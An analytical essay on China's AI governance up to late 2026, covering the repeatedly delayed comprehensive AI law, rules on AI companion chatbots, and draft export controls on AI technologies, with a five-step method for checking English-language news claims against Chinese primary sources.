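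People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the legislature closed a session on 6 November 2026 in which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization. If it had passed an AI law that day, it would almost certainly have been in the headline. There would probably also have been months of warning, because Chinese bills usually go through several readings. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists bills at their first, second and third readings in August, but no AI law.

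#### What did observers expect?

In 2024 a reader had good reason to expect China's AI law, since the State Council had put it in its plans two years running. Stanford's DigiChina had already held a forum, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), on a possible text.

Scholars' drafts made China's AI law look closer than it was. CSET translated one by Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, and introduced it as a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law". The full title identifies it as a draft for suggestions from scholars, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the government's text. By October 2026 at least four groups of scholars had written proposals, the latest at Zhejiang University. These proposals are good evidence of interest among law professors but weaker evidence about the government, since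 Geopolitechs found that much of the academic debate had little influence on policy.

In late 2025, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. This proposal would attract anyone worried about loss of control. But Zhou also acknowledged, as AI Safety in China reported, that China's legal scholars disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law at all. An English summary that mentioned only the proposal would make China seem much closer to adopting such a power than it was.

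Observers did better in 2025. In May, AI Safety in China concluded that Beijing was in no rush to pass an AI law, and 18 months later there still wasn't one. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of the draft that CSET translated, insisted that the approach was evolving, not stalling, but almost any outcome would fit that claim. Zhang deserves credit for a more specific suggestion, that lawmakers might first add AI to existing laws such as the one on road traffic. In August 2026, they reviewed a traffic bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

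Some later readings underestimated the prospects for a comprehensive AI law. On 1 December 2025, MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (2025) described the law as on hold, but the tone of official statements changed within months. In March 2026, the economic planning agency called for progress on AI legislation, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. In May, the State Council promised to speed up a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

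Even then, English readers could miss that the legislature had listed AI only as a reserve item, to take up if circumstances allowed. The interview in Legal Daily explains this, but the excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) omit it and keep the statement that China intends to speed up its work on legislation. Omissions usually lead observers to underestimate Chinese activity, but this one made an AI law seem closer than it was.

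AI legislation has now appeared in four yearly plans in a row, and no law or official draft has followed. A fifth mention would be weak evidence that a law is imminent, but a bill reaching its first reading would be strong evidence.

### A rule that came sooner than expected

Observers have also underestimated what China would do. When the second version of the safety framework came out in September 2025, Geopolitechs described Chinese AI governance as having entered a "calmer phase", with the CAC in no hurry to issue binding rules. Three months later, regulators published draft rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued the final version, which took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes it as softer than the draft overall but stricter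 on child protection.

Geopolitechs was describing the situation at the time and gave no odds, so its reading is better described as outdated than as a failed forecast. Explicit forecasts would be much more useful. If an analyst had put the chance of a new binding CAC rule by July 2026 at 20% and the rule was then issued, that one miss would prove little. But after 50 such forecasts, anyone could check whether the analyst tended to expect too much of China or too little.

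### How to check a claim

On 16 October 2026 Fortune ran an Associated Press story by Chan (2026). Its page title, which browsers and search engines usually display, is *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. The claim that China "implements" restrictions on AI exports can be checked in five steps.

1. Find the Chinese original. It is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice on the commerce ministry's website. The notice invites comments until 15 November on adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The restrictions were therefore only a proposal, and the headline on Fortune's own page has "plans". But one duty did begin at once, which Chan's story leaves out. Exporters have to register the listed technologies before they sell or license them abroad.

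A page in Chinese may itself be a secondhand report. In July 2026 the technology news site IT之家 ran a headline with a promise of faster progress on the AI Law, but the article contains no such promise. The original source would be a transcript of the press conference.

2. Identify the issuing body and the force of the text. The commerce and science ministries issued the notice under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. Once the revised catalogue takes effect, companies will have to obey it. Until then, only the registration duty binds them. As with the July meetings, someone who followed only the CAC could have missed it.

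3. Look for a second source with a different incentive. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) appears to be the same Associated Press story under another headline, so it adds nothing. Reuters competes with the Associated Press, and it also called the controls a proposal. Xinhua relays the ministry's own explanation. The ministry would gain by looking firm, so it is believable when it presents its own measure as a draft. Xinhua adds that the draft would ban 14 of the technologies and restrict 26.

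4. Ask what would have been visible if the claim were false. If China had not yet put the restrictions into force, one would expect a deadline for comments, an address to send them to, and interim arrangements until the final version. The notice has all three.

The ministry's claim that the controls would help keep AI under human control is harder to test. If that were the main aim, the draft should be strictest about open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies once they are released. Instead, the ministry promised nearly immediate automatic licences for open-source releases and left out technology that is already public. A proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code fits the stated aim, but 12 solar technologies on the same list have nothing to do with it. The ministry probably chose some of the items for safety and many of the others for industrial advantage.

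5. Look for follow-through a year later. In October 2027 a reader should check whether the final catalogue exists and whether it still restricts models with two trillion or more parameters, as the draft would. It would also help to know whether the ministry has refused anyone a licence.

The last step also works for analysts' predictions. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (August 2026), Cheung and Wang expected China to release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones within the country. The October draft has similar tiers, but its automatic licences look lighter than the review they expected. AI Safety in China headlined its analysis of the draft "not the end of open weight".

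Another prediction is still open. After a State Council meeting on 29 June 2026, Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) said that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". If, by the summer of 2027, developers still don't have to pass any new safety test before releasing a model, the prediction was at least premature.
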